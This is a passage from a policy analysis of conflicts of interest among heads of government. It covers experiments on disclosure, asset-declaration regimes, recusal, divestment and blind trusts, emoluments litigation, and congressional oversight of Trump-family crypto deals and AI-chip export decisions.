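| For a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers whose conflict was disclosed raised their advice by another $4. Guessers who were told of the conflict marked the advice down by about $6 instead of $3.35, which wasn't enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less than guessers who didn't know about the conflict, while the advisers earned more.

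Later experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found signs of two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Some advisers exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount what they said. Others seemed to feel that the warning had freed them from the duty to be fair, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Listeners corrected for the bias better when they could compare the biased advice directly with unbiased advice.

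*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people whose adviser disclosed a conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure weakened when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

But disclosure helped in some conditions. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure was beneficial when the people receiving advice could punish the adviser at some cost to themselves. In the original coin experiment, nobody could refuse the conflict or punish an adviser.

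In the laboratory, the person who hears about the adviser's conflict also makes the final choice. With a chip licence, the public hears about the president's conflict but he makes the choice, so citizens can discount his reasons without changing the decision. The guessers are more like Lorn, the invented ally that must decide whether to believe Varra's assurances. The evidence from the jars suggests that Lorn would become more suspicious after learning of the family's stake, but possibly not suspicious enough.

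The most hopeful finding for chip policy is that people avoid conflicts they would have to reveal. If the Trump family had known that a buyer's name would become public within weeks, it might have looked for a different investor, or Tahnoon might have withdrawn. It's also possible that neither would have cared, since World Liberty openly announced another Emirati fund's use of its stablecoin in May 2025.

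### Asset declarations across countries

Simeon Djankov, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer collected the rules on financial disclosure by members of parliament in 175 countries for *Disclosure by Politicians* (2010). About two-thirds of the countries had some disclosure law, but fewer than a third made the declarations public. On average, citizens could obtain less than a sixth of the potentially useful information in practice.

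In a cross-country study, countries with public disclosure had better government, including less corruption, but countries where politicians disclosed only to parliament did not show this pattern. This fits the idea that disclosure needs an audience outside the ruling group, because a parliament that receives a declaration in confidence may have reason to ignore it. The comparison can't establish cause, because countries that were richer, more democratic and had a freer press also disclosed more. Clean politicians also have less reason to oppose disclosure. Another limitation is that the study covered legislators, who rarely decide individual licences.

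*Indecent Disclosures*, Szakonyi's study of Russia, comes closer to showing an effect. It examines a new rule that required local councillors to declare their income and assets. Because councils held elections in different years, Szakonyi could compare those that voted before the rule applied with those that voted after. Under the rule, fewer incumbents sought another term, and fewer people with suspicious financial histories stood for election.

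The likely reason for this result, despite Russia's weak courts and little press freedom, is that councillors could lose their seats over a missing or false declaration, which made them vulnerable to prosecutors. The same power can be used to remove critics over clerical errors, and some of the people who stood down may have been honest but unwilling to take that risk.

Disclosure had much less effect at the top of the Russian state, where the officials it embarrassed controlled the consequences. Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation compared senior officials' declared incomes with their houses and published the results to audiences of millions. In 2021 a court banned the foundation as extremist, and in 2023 Russia stopped publishing individual declarations by members of parliament.

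Ukraine's experience shows that disclosure depends heavily on penalties. From 2016 its officials had to file detailed declarations in a public online register. In October 2020 the Constitutional Court struck down criminal penalties for false declarations, after anti-corruption officials had questioned the declarations of some of the court's judges. After a public outcry, parliament restored penalties within weeks. The government had to answer to voters and foreign lenders who cared about the register.

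### Who could act on the information

The Journal's article made public what the filings had not. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) cited it in a letter about the sheikh's interest in advanced chips, and reporters questioned Trump about it. Five months later, in July 2026, BIS issued the rule that favoured G42 and MGX. Publicity may have made the administration more careful in ways nobody can see, but it did not prevent another large benefit to the same counterparty.

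The people who wanted to respond had little power. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) six days after the rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Trump to release an updated account of his cryptocurrency earnings within a week. She could only ask, because his next annual report is not due until 15 May 2027. The officials who could investigate work for the president, and his party controlled both houses of Congress.

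Better filing rules would cost little and probably still help. Presidents-elect could be required to report a sale within 45 days and name any buyer of a large stake in a family company. With that requirement, the Emirati deal would have been public by 1 April 2025, about six weeks before the framework with the UAE, even if OGE had taken its full 30 days to publish the report. Members of Congress could have asked about the deal while officials were still negotiating, and allies could have asked for firmer guarantees. But in July 2026 Congress already had the information, and the rule took effect on the day it was published.

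## Recusal, divestment and blind trusts: law and practice

Recusal and divestment go further than disclosure. A leader who recuses keeps the asset but takes no part in the decision, while a leader who divests gives up the asset and can still decide. A blind trust lets the leader keep both, but an independent manager runs the assets without telling the leader what they are. American law requires nearly all executive branch officials to recuse themselves, but not the president or vice president.

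### The statute and its exemption

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an executive-branch official to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter if he knows he has a financial interest in it. The interests of a spouse, minor child, general partner or employer count as his own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2019), a particular matter focuses on specific people or on a small, identifiable class of them, so a chip licence for one company qualifies but a policy that affects a large and diverse group does not. The ban applies only if the decision would also have a direct and predictable effect on the official's interest. An official who fails to recuse himself when required can face up to five years in prison, unless the person who appointed him has waived the conflict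 as too small to matter.

Section 202(c) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code excludes the president and vice president from the terms "officer" and "employee." The original statute did not mention them. In 1974, while Congress was considering Nelson Rockefeller for vice president, acting attorney general Laurence Silberman advised that section 208 probably did not cover either office because applying it to the president might be unconstitutional. Congress wrote the exemption into law in 1989.

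The Justice Department had two constitutional concerns about requiring presidents to recuse. Recusal might leave a president unable to carry out duties that the Constitution gives to nobody else, and requiring it might add a qualification for the presidency to the Constitution's three, which are age, residence and citizenship. No court has ruled on either argument. The first is serious for signing bills or granting pardons, but weaker for chip licences, since Congress created the licensing system by statute. The second seems weaker still, because a president who hands over one decision remains president. Congress has already imposed one recusal duty on presidents through the STOCK Act of 2012, which requires a president who is negotiating a future job to stay out of matters that the negotiation touches.

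The Office of Government Ethics agreed in 1983 that the conflict-of-interest laws do not bind presidents, but said that as a matter of policy they should act "as if they are so bound". Nobody can enforce this advice. If a cabinet secretary had knowingly held as much Nvidia stock as Trump did and, without a waiver, let the company sell H200 chips to China, he would probably have committed a crime.

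Section 208 fits the Emirati deal less well because a defence lawyer could argue that a chip licence's effect on World Liberty Financial is speculative. The stakes of Trump's adult sons would not count. A separate ethics rule on impartiality covers business relationships, but it carries no criminal penalty and also exempts the president. If Congress simply extended section 208 to presidents, the law might still miss this larger conflict of interest, though it would cover the smaller one.

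### Who would decide instead

A president who recused themselves from a chip licensing decision would normally leave it to the commerce secretary. The president can dismiss the secretary, who could easily guess which outcome the president wanted.

A president's financial conflicts also affect lower-ranking officials. While Trump was president-elect, a senator asked the U.S. Office of Government Ethics what guidance it had given agencies on matters involving the Trump Organization, which reportedly leased federal property and had regulatory cases pending. The officials handling those cases would soon work for the company's owner.

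The vice president is the one senior member of the executive branch whom a president cannot dismiss. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, a president can temporarily hand over power to the vice president, and several have done so for a few hours during medical procedures. This would be a clumsy way to recuse from a licensing decision, since it transfers every presidential power at once. The vice president may also not be independent, since one who hopes to win the next election needs the president's supporters.

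Recusal still has some value when the deputy who takes over depends on the president. The deputy would at least read the forecasts without a financial stake, which should reduce the bias seen in the bargaining experiments. If the president later phoned the deputy about the matter, the call would break a public promise, and a witness could report it. Both benefits would be larger if the deputy had to record the licensing staff's recommendation, and any reason for overruling it, in a file that Congress could see.

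### What happens to the asset

Federal law does not generally require officials to sell assets that create conflicts of interest, although ethics officers can order a sale in individual cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government*. Ethics officers cannot order a president to sell. A president can choose among several arrangements, ranging from managed accounts, which the White House says hold Trump's shares, to an outright sale. These arrangements differ mainly in how much financial motive they leave the president.

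| Arrangement | Who runs the asset | What the leader knows | Motive that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managed account | Outside manager | What the account holds, from reports and filings | All of it |
| Family-run trust | Relatives | Which businesses the family owns | All of it |
| Qualified blind trust | Independent trustee | What went in, but not what the trustee has since bought | Shrinks as the trustee sells the original assets |
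| Broad mutual funds | Fund manager | That he owns a slice of the market | A general interest in share prices |
| Outright sale | The buyer | Nothing left to know | None, once the buyer has paid in full |

Under the Ethics in Government Act, the trustee of a qualified blind trust cannot be a relative or associate of the official, and the Office of Government Ethics must approve both the trustee and the terms. Anything the official puts into the trust still counts as his own interest until the trustee reports selling it, because he knows what he put in. Blind trusts therefore suit listed shares, which a trustee can sell within a week, far better than a family company.

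*Remarks of Walter M. Shaub, Jr*, a speech Shaub gave as director of the Office of Government Ethics just before Trump's first inauguration, says that every president from Jimmy Carter to Barack Obama either set up a blind trust or held only assets that posed no conflict, such as diversified mutual funds. The tradition was not always strict, since Carter's trustee, Charles Kirbo, was a close friend and adviser.

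### Leaving the business to the children

Trump kept his companies in both terms and had his sons run them. His lawyer Sheri Dillon made the best case for this in January 2017. She argued that a blind trust would be a pretence because Trump would still know he owned Trump Tower, that a forced sale would wreck a company he had spent his life building, and that people would suspect any buyer of overpaying to win favour. The White House still cites the sons' management when it denies a conflict of interest.

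Dillon was right about blind trusts, but her argument supports selling the business or accepting that the conflict exists. It does not show that changing the manager removes the conflict. Trump still benefits from the trust, and he reported income from the World Liberty sale even though his sons handled the business. Even if he received nothing, he might care about a payment to his children, as many parents would.

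Shaub responded to the worry about overpayment by saying that nominees for other offices routinely sell companies and have them valued by accepted industry standards. The Emirati deal was a partial sale of a family company, but it created a worse conflict than it removed, because the buyers still owed half the price and their backer had business with the US government. Divestment works only if the price is independently checked, the buyer wants nothing from the government and the seller receives all the money before taking office.

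Voluntary promises have gaps too. In January 2025 the Trump Organization pledged to make no new deals with foreign governments, but kept the right to deal with private foreign companies. The pledge did not cover the World Liberty contract that followed within days, because World Liberty is a separate business and the buyer was formally a private company.

Officials bound by section 208 can also divest by transferring assets to their children. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave up his stake in the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald in 2025 by transferring it to trusts for his children. The transfer was lawful, but his family still has a financial interest in the firm's success.

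### Carney and Brookfield

Canada's Conflict of Interest Act requires the prime minister and other ministers to sell their listed shares or put them in a blind trust, and to stay out of decisions that would further their private interests. An ethics commissioner who reports to Parliament investigates complaints.

Mark Carney chaired Brookfield Asset Management until January 2025, two months before he became prime minister. Brookfield is one of the world's largest infrastructure investors, and in November 2025 it launched a programme to invest up to $100bn in AI data centres and the power to run them, with Nvidia as a partner. Canada's policies on computing capacity, energy and foreign investment all affect Brookfield. At the end of 2024 Carney held 409,300 Brookfield stock options worth about US$6.8m, according to Parliament Audit's *The Prime Minister Still Holds $6.8 Million in Brookfield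 Stock Options* (2026). Each dollar rise in the share price would add roughly $400,000 to their value.

Carney put his assets in a blind trust, so the trustee may have since sold the options without telling him. But he knows what went in and has reason to expect that some of it is still there. In April 2026 the House of Commons ethics committee said a blind trust was not enough.

The second part of the arrangement is a conflict-of-interest screen that keeps files about listed companies away from the prime minister. His chief of staff and the Clerk of the Privy Council, the country's most senior civil servant, run it. Both owe their jobs to him, so the screen has the same weakness as recusal in favour of a commerce secretary. The public usually doesn't learn which files they have withheld from him.

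The campaign group Democracy Watch told Peltz (2026), in *Carney knowingly profiting off investments, experts say*, that the screen covers 103 companies while Brookfield invests in more than 2,000. Many of the companies left out may never need anything from Ottawa. A larger gap is that the Act does not treat decisions of general application as conflicts, so Carney can set policy for all data centres, including Brookfield's, without breaking it.

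Duff Conacher, a co-founder of Democracy Watch, argues that Carney has as many financial conflicts as Trump and differs only in having no family businesses. That difference is important because a foreign government can buy into a family business on generous terms, but it can't do the same through Carney's options or Trump's Nvidia shares. Nobody has publicly shown that Carney made a decision in order to help the company in which he holds options.

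No conflict-of-interest screen covered the satellite company Telesat when it won a C$2.3bn federal contract in August 2026 (Walsh 2026, *PM Carney asks ethics watchdog to impose conflict-of-interest screen*). Carney has been friends for nearly two decades with Dan Goldberg, who runs the company. The friendship is a possible conflict of interest but not a financial entanglement. Carney says that he took no part in the award and had told the commissioner about the friendship. On 13 November, after the Conservatives requested an investigation, he asked the commissioner to add Telesat to his screens "out of an abundance of caution". Two weeks later John Brassard, the Conservative chair of the ethics committee, was calling on him to divest fully before the government awarded further contracts (Legree 2026, *Q&A*).

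The commissioner's independence is the strongest part of the Canadian system, and the penalties are the weakest. Successive commissioners found in 2017 and 2019 that Carney's predecessor, Justin Trudeau, had broken the Act. The Act provided no fine for either breach, and Trudeau remained in office until 2025.

### Babiš and Agrofert

Andrej Babiš, the Czech prime minister, built Agrofert, a large farming, food and chemicals group that receives European Union subsidies. He has now tried trusts twice, first in 2017, when he was in government and moved Agrofert into two trusts that named him as beneficiary. One of the trustees was a senior Agrofert manager, and Babiš's wife sat on the board that supervised them. In a report published in 2021, European Commission auditors concluded that he still controlled the company and had a conflict of interest. Agrofert firms received more than 6.1bn crowns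 in farm subsidies under his earlier governments, according to Novinky's *Poprvé pohromadě* (2026). Most large farming groups receive large subsidies, so the total doesn't show favouritism.

Babiš returned to office on 9 December 2025 and moved his Agrofert shares into a new trust, RSVP Trust, in February 2026. He promised he would never get the company back and that his children would benefit only after his death. Before the transfer he had received 4.25bn crowns from Agrofert, according to Novinky's *Babiš od Agrofertu inkasoval 4,25 miliardy korun* (2026). He says he neither owns the company nor profits from it. The Czech farm-subsidy agency accepted the new trust on the advice of outside lawyers and resumed payments in April.

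The Commission obtained its own legal assessment and concluded in September that the trust does not resolve Babiš's conflict of interest, as Domácí Politika's *Babišův svěřenský fond podle Komise střet zájmů neřeší* (2026) reported. It held back €3.18m. It also told the Czech authorities not to claim for any operations since the day Babiš took office that involved companies he controlled or was linked to, inside or outside the trust, according to Agris.cz's *EK kvůli Babišovi pozastavila část dotací Agrofertu* (2026). EU conflict-of-interest rules cover family ties, so an inheritance for his children may count even if Babiš himself gets nothing.

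The Commission exempted direct payments to farmers, which it considers at low risk of influence. Those payments follow a formula based largely on land area, whereas officials choose which projects to support from the rural development fund. Similarly, officials have more discretion in drawing up a list of approved chip buyers than in applying a general chip rule.

The dispute was still open in late 2026. In an October letter to the campaign group Transparency International, a senior Commission official stopped calling the conflict "potential" and warned of suspended payments and financial corrections, according to Domácí Politika's *Komise píše o Babišově střetu zájmů už bez slova „potenciální“* (2026). That month the subsidy agency refused to say what safeguards it was using, according to Novinky's *Babišův trust nestačí ani u zemědělských dotací, potvrdila Komise Novinkám* (2026). European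 prosecutors have also opened a case about the subsidies, which is at an early stage. Babiš says the Commission is responding to complaints from the Czech opposition. In November he still maintained that the trust had solved the problem, according to Vojíř's *Jak Agrofert čerpá miliardy* (2026).

The Commission can act because it holds part of the money and Babiš cannot dismiss its officials. But the penalty may not fall on Agrofert. Týden.cz's *Evropská komise dočasně pozastavila proplacení části dotací firmám Agrofertu* (2026) explained that the Czech agency pays Agrofert out of its own budget and then claims the money back from Brussels. If the Commission refuses, Czech taxpayers bear the loss unless the agency recovers the money from the prime minister's former company. There is no equivalent check on an American president's chip decisions, because no outside body pays for them.

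### Bills to limit what American leaders own

In July 2025 the Senate Homeland Security Committee voted eight to seven to approve a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley that would stop members of Congress, presidents and vice presidents from owning individual shares. Hawley was the only Republican to vote for it. The bill would not have made Trump sell anything during his current term, but he attacked Hawley for supporting it. In January 2026 a House committee approved a milder bill that covered only Congress and let members keep shares they already owned.

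Democrats have concentrated on cryptocurrency. Senator Adam Schiff's COIN Act would bar presidents, other senior officials and their immediate families from issuing or promoting crypto assets. When Congress passed a law on stablecoins in July 2025, Democrats failed to add a ban covering the president's family business. Bills not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. A president can also veto a bill that would make him sell assets, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

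Opponents say that such bans would discourage successful people from standing for office. Szakonyi's study of Russian councils gives this some support, though the disclosure rule there also put off people with suspicious finances. Carney, a wealthy man, stood for office under Canada's stricter rules. How much a candidate gives up depends on what they own. Someone with $50m in shares can move the money into index funds and lose nothing but any tax on the sale, which Congress could postpone, while the founder of a family company has to give up something that may be irreplaceable.

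A ban on ownership is less open to a separation-of-powers objection than compulsory recusal, because a president who has sold his Nvidia shares can make every decision the Constitution assigns to him. Critics can still argue that a ban adds a qualification for office, since a candidate would have to sell in order to serve. But limits on a president's private finances are not new. Presidents already have to publish their finances, and the Constitution forbids them certain payments, known as emoluments.

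Relatives are the hardest to legislate for. Hawley's approach does little about a company run by adult sons, while Schiff's would restrict relatives who never sought office. Congress could instead regulate large payments from foreign officials to relatives' companies. In the Varran case, the president's daughter could keep her fifth of the data-centre company, but the company could not sell shares to Osk's fund, or take any other large payment from a foreign official, while her parent was in office or about to take office. Such a rule would have covered the World Liberty sale if it applied from election day. It would not address Trump's Nvidia shares, where it would be simpler to sell them or move the money into a broad fund.

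## Courts, Congress and independent agencies as checks

Ethics officers and deputies can do little about a president's business deals if he can fire them or ignore their advice. Judges and members of Congress don't work for him. They can rule a payment unlawful, force witnesses to testify or take some chip decisions away from him, though usually only after years of litigation or with votes from both parties.

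### What the Constitution forbids

The main American conflict-of-interest statute exempts the president, but the Justice Department has long accepted that the Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause applies to him. The clause bars federal office-holders from taking "any present, emolument, office, or title, of any kind whatever" from a king, prince or foreign state unless Congress consents, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court ends two emolument suits against Trump* (2021). The Domestic Emoluments Clause bars the president from receiving any emolument beyond his salary from the federal government or the states.

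The drafters of the Constitution knew the European custom of giving presents to foreign diplomats and wanted to keep that kind of influence out of American government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emoluments Clauses of the U.S. Constitution*. They left the word "emolument" undefined. Trump's lawyers argued that it means payment for holding an office or doing a job, so a hotel owner receives no emolument when the hotel rents rooms to a foreign embassy at the usual rate. His opponents argued that it covers any profit, gain or advantage, including the profit on the rooms.

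The broad reading fits the text better, because the words "of any kind whatever" would add little if ordinary commercial profit never counted. Both trial judges who decided the question during Trump's first term adopted the broad reading. The practical case for the narrow reading is that the broad one, taken literally, might stop a president from holding a foreign government's bonds or earning royalties when a foreign public university buys his book.

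Even on that reading, the Emirati purchase of 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial isn't a clear violation. The buyer was formally a private company, so a court would have to treat its money as coming from the Emirati state, or treat its backer, Sheikh Tahnoon, as a "prince" under the clause. The Trump family signed the contract four days before the clause began to apply to Trump, though it probably received the second half of the price after he took office. The clause also doesn't cover adult children, so only Trump's own share would count. A stronger claim might concern the fund MGX, which used World Liberty's stablecoin for a $2bn investment while Trump was president. If MGX belongs to the state, part of the interest on that money is a profit that a foreign government chose to direct to him.

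Trump's Nvidia shares raise no such question, because Nvidia is not a government.

### Four years of litigation without an answer

Three sets of plaintiffs sued Trump over emoluments in 2017: a watchdog group joined by hotel and restaurant businesses, the governments of Maryland and the District of Columbia, and more than 200 members of Congress. None obtained a final ruling on whether he had violated the Constitution.

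The first obstacle was standing. A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A citizen's objection to a president taking foreign money is not enough, because every other citizen has the same complaint. The members of Congress said they had lost their constitutional right to vote on whether to consent to the payments. In February 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that this injury belonged to Congress as an institution and that individual members could not sue over it. Their lawyers stressed in the Constitutional Accountability Center's *On Emoluments, Court Did Not Approve President Trump’s Corrupt Conduct* that the court had not ruled on the merits.

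The hotels argued more persuasively that they lose bookings when foreign delegations stay at the president's hotel to please him. An appeals court in New York accepted this theory in 2019. But Trump had left office by the time the Supreme Court dealt with that case and the Maryland one in January 2021. The justices threw out the appeal rulings and ordered the lower courts to dismiss both cases as moot, because there was no longer a live dispute to settle. There has therefore been "no recent, definitive judicial interpretation of either clause", in the words of the Brennan Center, a liberal-leaning law institute at New York University.

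A president can win an emoluments case by waiting, because the suits lasted about 30 to 48 months and a presidential term lasts 48. In its later report on the clauses, the Brennan Center (2025) urged Congress to pass a law specifying which benefits are prohibited and who can enforce the ban. Such a law could name plaintiffs and set deadlines, though the courts would still require an actual injury.

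Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and either house could then vote to bring an emoluments suit in its own name. The 2020 ruling depended on the fact that the members of Congress were suing as individuals. Whether the courts would accept a suit by a house is an open question, since neither has ever brought one over emoluments.

### The Circle suit

In October 2026 a shareholder of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, brought a new suit based on the same argument about competition that the hotels made. USDC competes with World Liberty's USD1. If customers choose the president's coin because he is president, Circle loses business, and each Circle share is worth a little less.

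A shareholder in Circle is in a weaker position to sue than a hotel. American courts usually expect a harmed company to sue for itself, and an investor whose only loss is a lower share price normally can't. Circle may have good reasons not to sue, since it depends on federal regulators whom the president appoints. Harm to Circle is also easier to argue than to measure, because USDC is many times larger than USD1 and Circle's share price moves with interest rates and the whole cryptocurrency market. Circle's shares have traded publicly only since June 2025, a month after World Liberty announced the MGX deal, so anyone who bought them on the stock exchange could have known about the deal.

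The suit may also outlast Trump's term, which ends 27 months after the suit began. The first-term cases took longer than that. If the plaintiffs won completely, a judge could order Trump to stop receiving a profit, but the rule that lets the Emirati company G42 buy chips without a licence would remain in force. That rule is hard to challenge directly because Congress exempted export controls from most judicial review.

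The suit may be most useful for discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff could ask for messages about why MGX chose USD1. In the first term, the Maryland case reached the point of subpoenas to the Trump Organization before appeals halted it.

### Criminal law after the immunity ruling

Bribery is a crime for presidents as well as other officials, and no prosecutor has accused Trump of it over the chip decisions. A prosecution would now be very difficult. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers, such as the pardon, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for private acts. Congress created the chip-licensing system by statute, so a decision about a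 licence probably has presumptive immunity. To overcome that, a prosecutor would have to show that a charge would not intrude on the president's authority.

The ruling also limits the evidence prosecutors can use. Courts may not examine a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. In a bribery case, prosecutors could use the public record to show that he performed the act, and present evidence of what he demanded or received in return. They could not use testimony or private records from him or his advisers that probe the act itself. So a jury might never see a file showing that the White House had overruled the licensing staff.

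The majority worried that a president who feared prosecution by his successor would hesitate to make hard decisions. That is a serious concern in a country where each party's supporters have called for prosecuting the other's leaders. But the threat of later prosecution is also one of the few things that could deter a second-term president, and the ruling reduces it.

Presidential immunity does not protect relatives, envoys, business partners or cabinet secretaries, though a president can pardon them for federal crimes. Despite immunity, a congressional committee can also examine a president's motives, at least if it can obtain the documents.

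### What a minority can obtain

In February 2026, eleven days after the Wall Street Journal revealed the Emirati stake, fifteen House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate. In their letter (House Oversight Democrats, 2026), they asked whether the stake had influenced the approval of chip exports, whether the White House or the department had made the decision, whether career staff had objected, and who had initiated and approved each licence. They wrongly treated the preliminary ceiling of 500,000 chips as an approval, but answers to their questions would show what would probably have happened without the stake.

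In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the senior Democrats on five Senate panels asked the Republican chairs for immediate hearings where officials would explain under oath what they had known about the payments and when. Neither letter is known to have led to a report or a hearing on the Emirati stake.

An inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to Congress as well as to the head of the department, could have answered most of the House Democrats' questions. But the president can dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice, but declined to reinstate them. An acting inspector general who investigated the president's family would take a considerable personal risk. Trump also dismissed the director of the Office of Government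 Ethics in February 2025, early in a five-year term.

The minority did have one legal right under the export-control statute, which keeps licence applications from the public but entitles the chair or the senior minority member of the relevant committees to see them. But if the department ignores a minority member's request, the member can't issue a subpoena, and a court might not hear the complaint.

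### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Their committee chairs will then be able to subpoena records and testimony (NPR, *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list*, 2026), and the president cannot veto a subpoena.

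World Liberty is likely to be the first target, according to Gioino's *'Lawyer up'* (2026). Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, has said it will examine the family's cryptocurrency deals, Donald Trump Jr.'s business dealings and the role of relatives such as Jared Kushner. Democrats had been planning subpoenas since Trump's annual financial report came out in the summer, according to Deese's *Democrats prepare Trump financial investigations after $2.2 billion disclosure* (2026). On 18 November Garcia told two of Trump's sons, Kushner, Vice President JD Vance and others to preserve their documents, according to the Associated Press's *US Democrats prepare probes into Trump family, administration* (2026).

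The White House has begun to resist the promised investigations. Its counsel, William Scharf, warned that they "may cross the line into blatant criminality", according to PBS News' *Read the letter the White House’s top lawyer sent Rep. Garcia* (2026). A week later he told Democrats that officials did not have to answer their requests while they were in the minority, and that the purpose of the letters was to "harass and aggrandize" (Gooding, 2026, *White House Rebuffs Robert Garcia, Democrats’ Demands for Trump Circle Oversight*). The argument about minority status expires in January, but the objection to the letters' purpose probably won't, because officials who call an inquiry illegitimate can resist a subpoena on the same grounds.

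If an official defies a subpoena, the House can vote to hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The House can also sue, but that is slow. In 2019 the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed Trump's accounting firm, Mazars. The Supreme Court then set limits on congressional demands for a president's personal papers, and the two sides settled only in September 2022, after he had left office. The records the committee received showed at least $7.8m in payments from foreign governments to his businesses in his first term. It had received only part of the records when Republicans took over the House in 2023 and dropped the matter.

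Committees will probably learn more, and sooner, from banks and private companies, which cannot claim executive privilege and rarely want a fight with Congress. These sources could provide World Liberty's contract with its Emirati investors, the dates of the payments and the minutes of its board meetings, which would settle much of what is uncertain about the private side of the deal. The government's side is harder to investigate because the administration could claim privilege over any advice to the president about the UAE, and a subpoena cannot reach messages held in Abu Dhabi.

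Congressional pressure can come from the president's own party. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee, which Republicans still led, authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (CBS News, *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*, 2026). The committee wants to question him on 17 December about how Nvidia's chips reached China, and its chairman can use the subpoena if Lutnick doesn't appear. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, proposed it, and no senator objected aloud (Faisal, *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*, 2026). Lutnick had earlier withdrawn from a public hearing and offered a private interview, but the day before the vote he agreed to testify in public.

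The episode suggests that a credible threat can be enough. This may not hold for the president's finances, because smuggling to China worries both parties and Tillis, who is leaving the Senate, has little to fear from Trump.

### The Biden precedent

House Republicans have shown what a hostile majority can find out about a president's family. After taking control in January 2023, they investigated whether Joe Biden had used public office to help his relatives' foreign businesses. They subpoenaed banks, reviewed the Treasury's files of suspicious transaction reports and questioned former business partners of Biden's son Hunter. In their final report, in August 2024, they traced more than $27m from foreign sources to members of the Biden family and their associates.

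The committees traced the money well but were much less successful at connecting it to decisions. They showed that Hunter Biden had traded on the family name and that his father had sometimes met or spoken to his associates, but they did not show that Joe Biden had received foreign money himself or had changed a policy in return. The report nevertheless concluded that he had committed impeachable offences. One of the most serious claims, that a Ukrainian energy company had bribed him, came from an FBI informant who later pleaded guilty to inventing it. The House never voted to impeach, and Biden pardoned his son and several other relatives before leaving office.

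The Trump inquiry will start with more evidence than the Biden inquiry did. Trump acknowledges co-owning World Liberty, he personally received part of the proceeds from the sale, and the buyer was dealing with his government while he was president. Most of the Biden family's payments date from after Biden left the vice-presidency or from years when he had little say over the matters involved. But both inquiries lack evidence linking the payments to official decisions. Bank records can confirm that the Emiratis paid $500m, which is already public, but they can't show why BIS singled out MGX.

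A fair inquiry into Trump would require evidence that the money changed an official act, the standard that Biden's defenders demanded. It would also publish evidence to the contrary, such as a staff memo from before January 2025 recommending chip sales to the UAE. Partisan committees have little reason to do this. Inquiries led by both parties have more credibility, but few Republicans have so far shown interest in joining one about the president's family.

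### Reviewing chip exports like arms sales

Congress could also take part in decisions about chip exports. On 21 January 2026, eight days after BIS relaxed its policy on selling H200 chips to China, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). The bill, which has support from both parties, would subject chip exports to oversight like that for arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

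Lawfare explains that the bill divides chips into two tiers. The first covers chips such as the H200, which the administration now considers case by case. The second covers more advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, and the bill would temporarily ban their sale to China. A Senate version followed in April, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It would require the Commerce Department to make certain certifications and notify Congress 30 days before approving a licence for a country of concern, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for hawkish foreign policy. The Senate version would also speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies.

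In July congressional leaders planned to add the bill and two related ones to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). By then the ban on Blackwell-class chips had been shortened from at least two years to at least 18 months. One companion bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to track the location or inventory of advanced chips abroad. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict chip-making equipment.

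None of these measures was law on 4 December, and a similar effort had failed a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers before Chinese ones, passed the Senate as part of the 2025 defence bill but was dropped from the final text after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. But attaching the new measures to the defence bill makes them harder to veto. Trump's veto of the defence bill in December 2020 was the only one Congress overrode in his first term.

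The arms-sale procedure has a discouraging record. The government must notify Congress of large sales, and Congress can then pass a resolution of disapproval, but it has never blocked a sale this way. A majority vote in both houses would have been enough until 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto. Since then, stopping a sale that the president wants has required a two-thirds vote in each house.

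Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when both houses voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 both houses voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE after Trump had used an emergency declaration to skip the review period, and he vetoed those resolutions too. In June 2025 senators trying to block a sale to the UAE cited MGX's use of the Trump family's stablecoin, but the Senate rejected their attempt.

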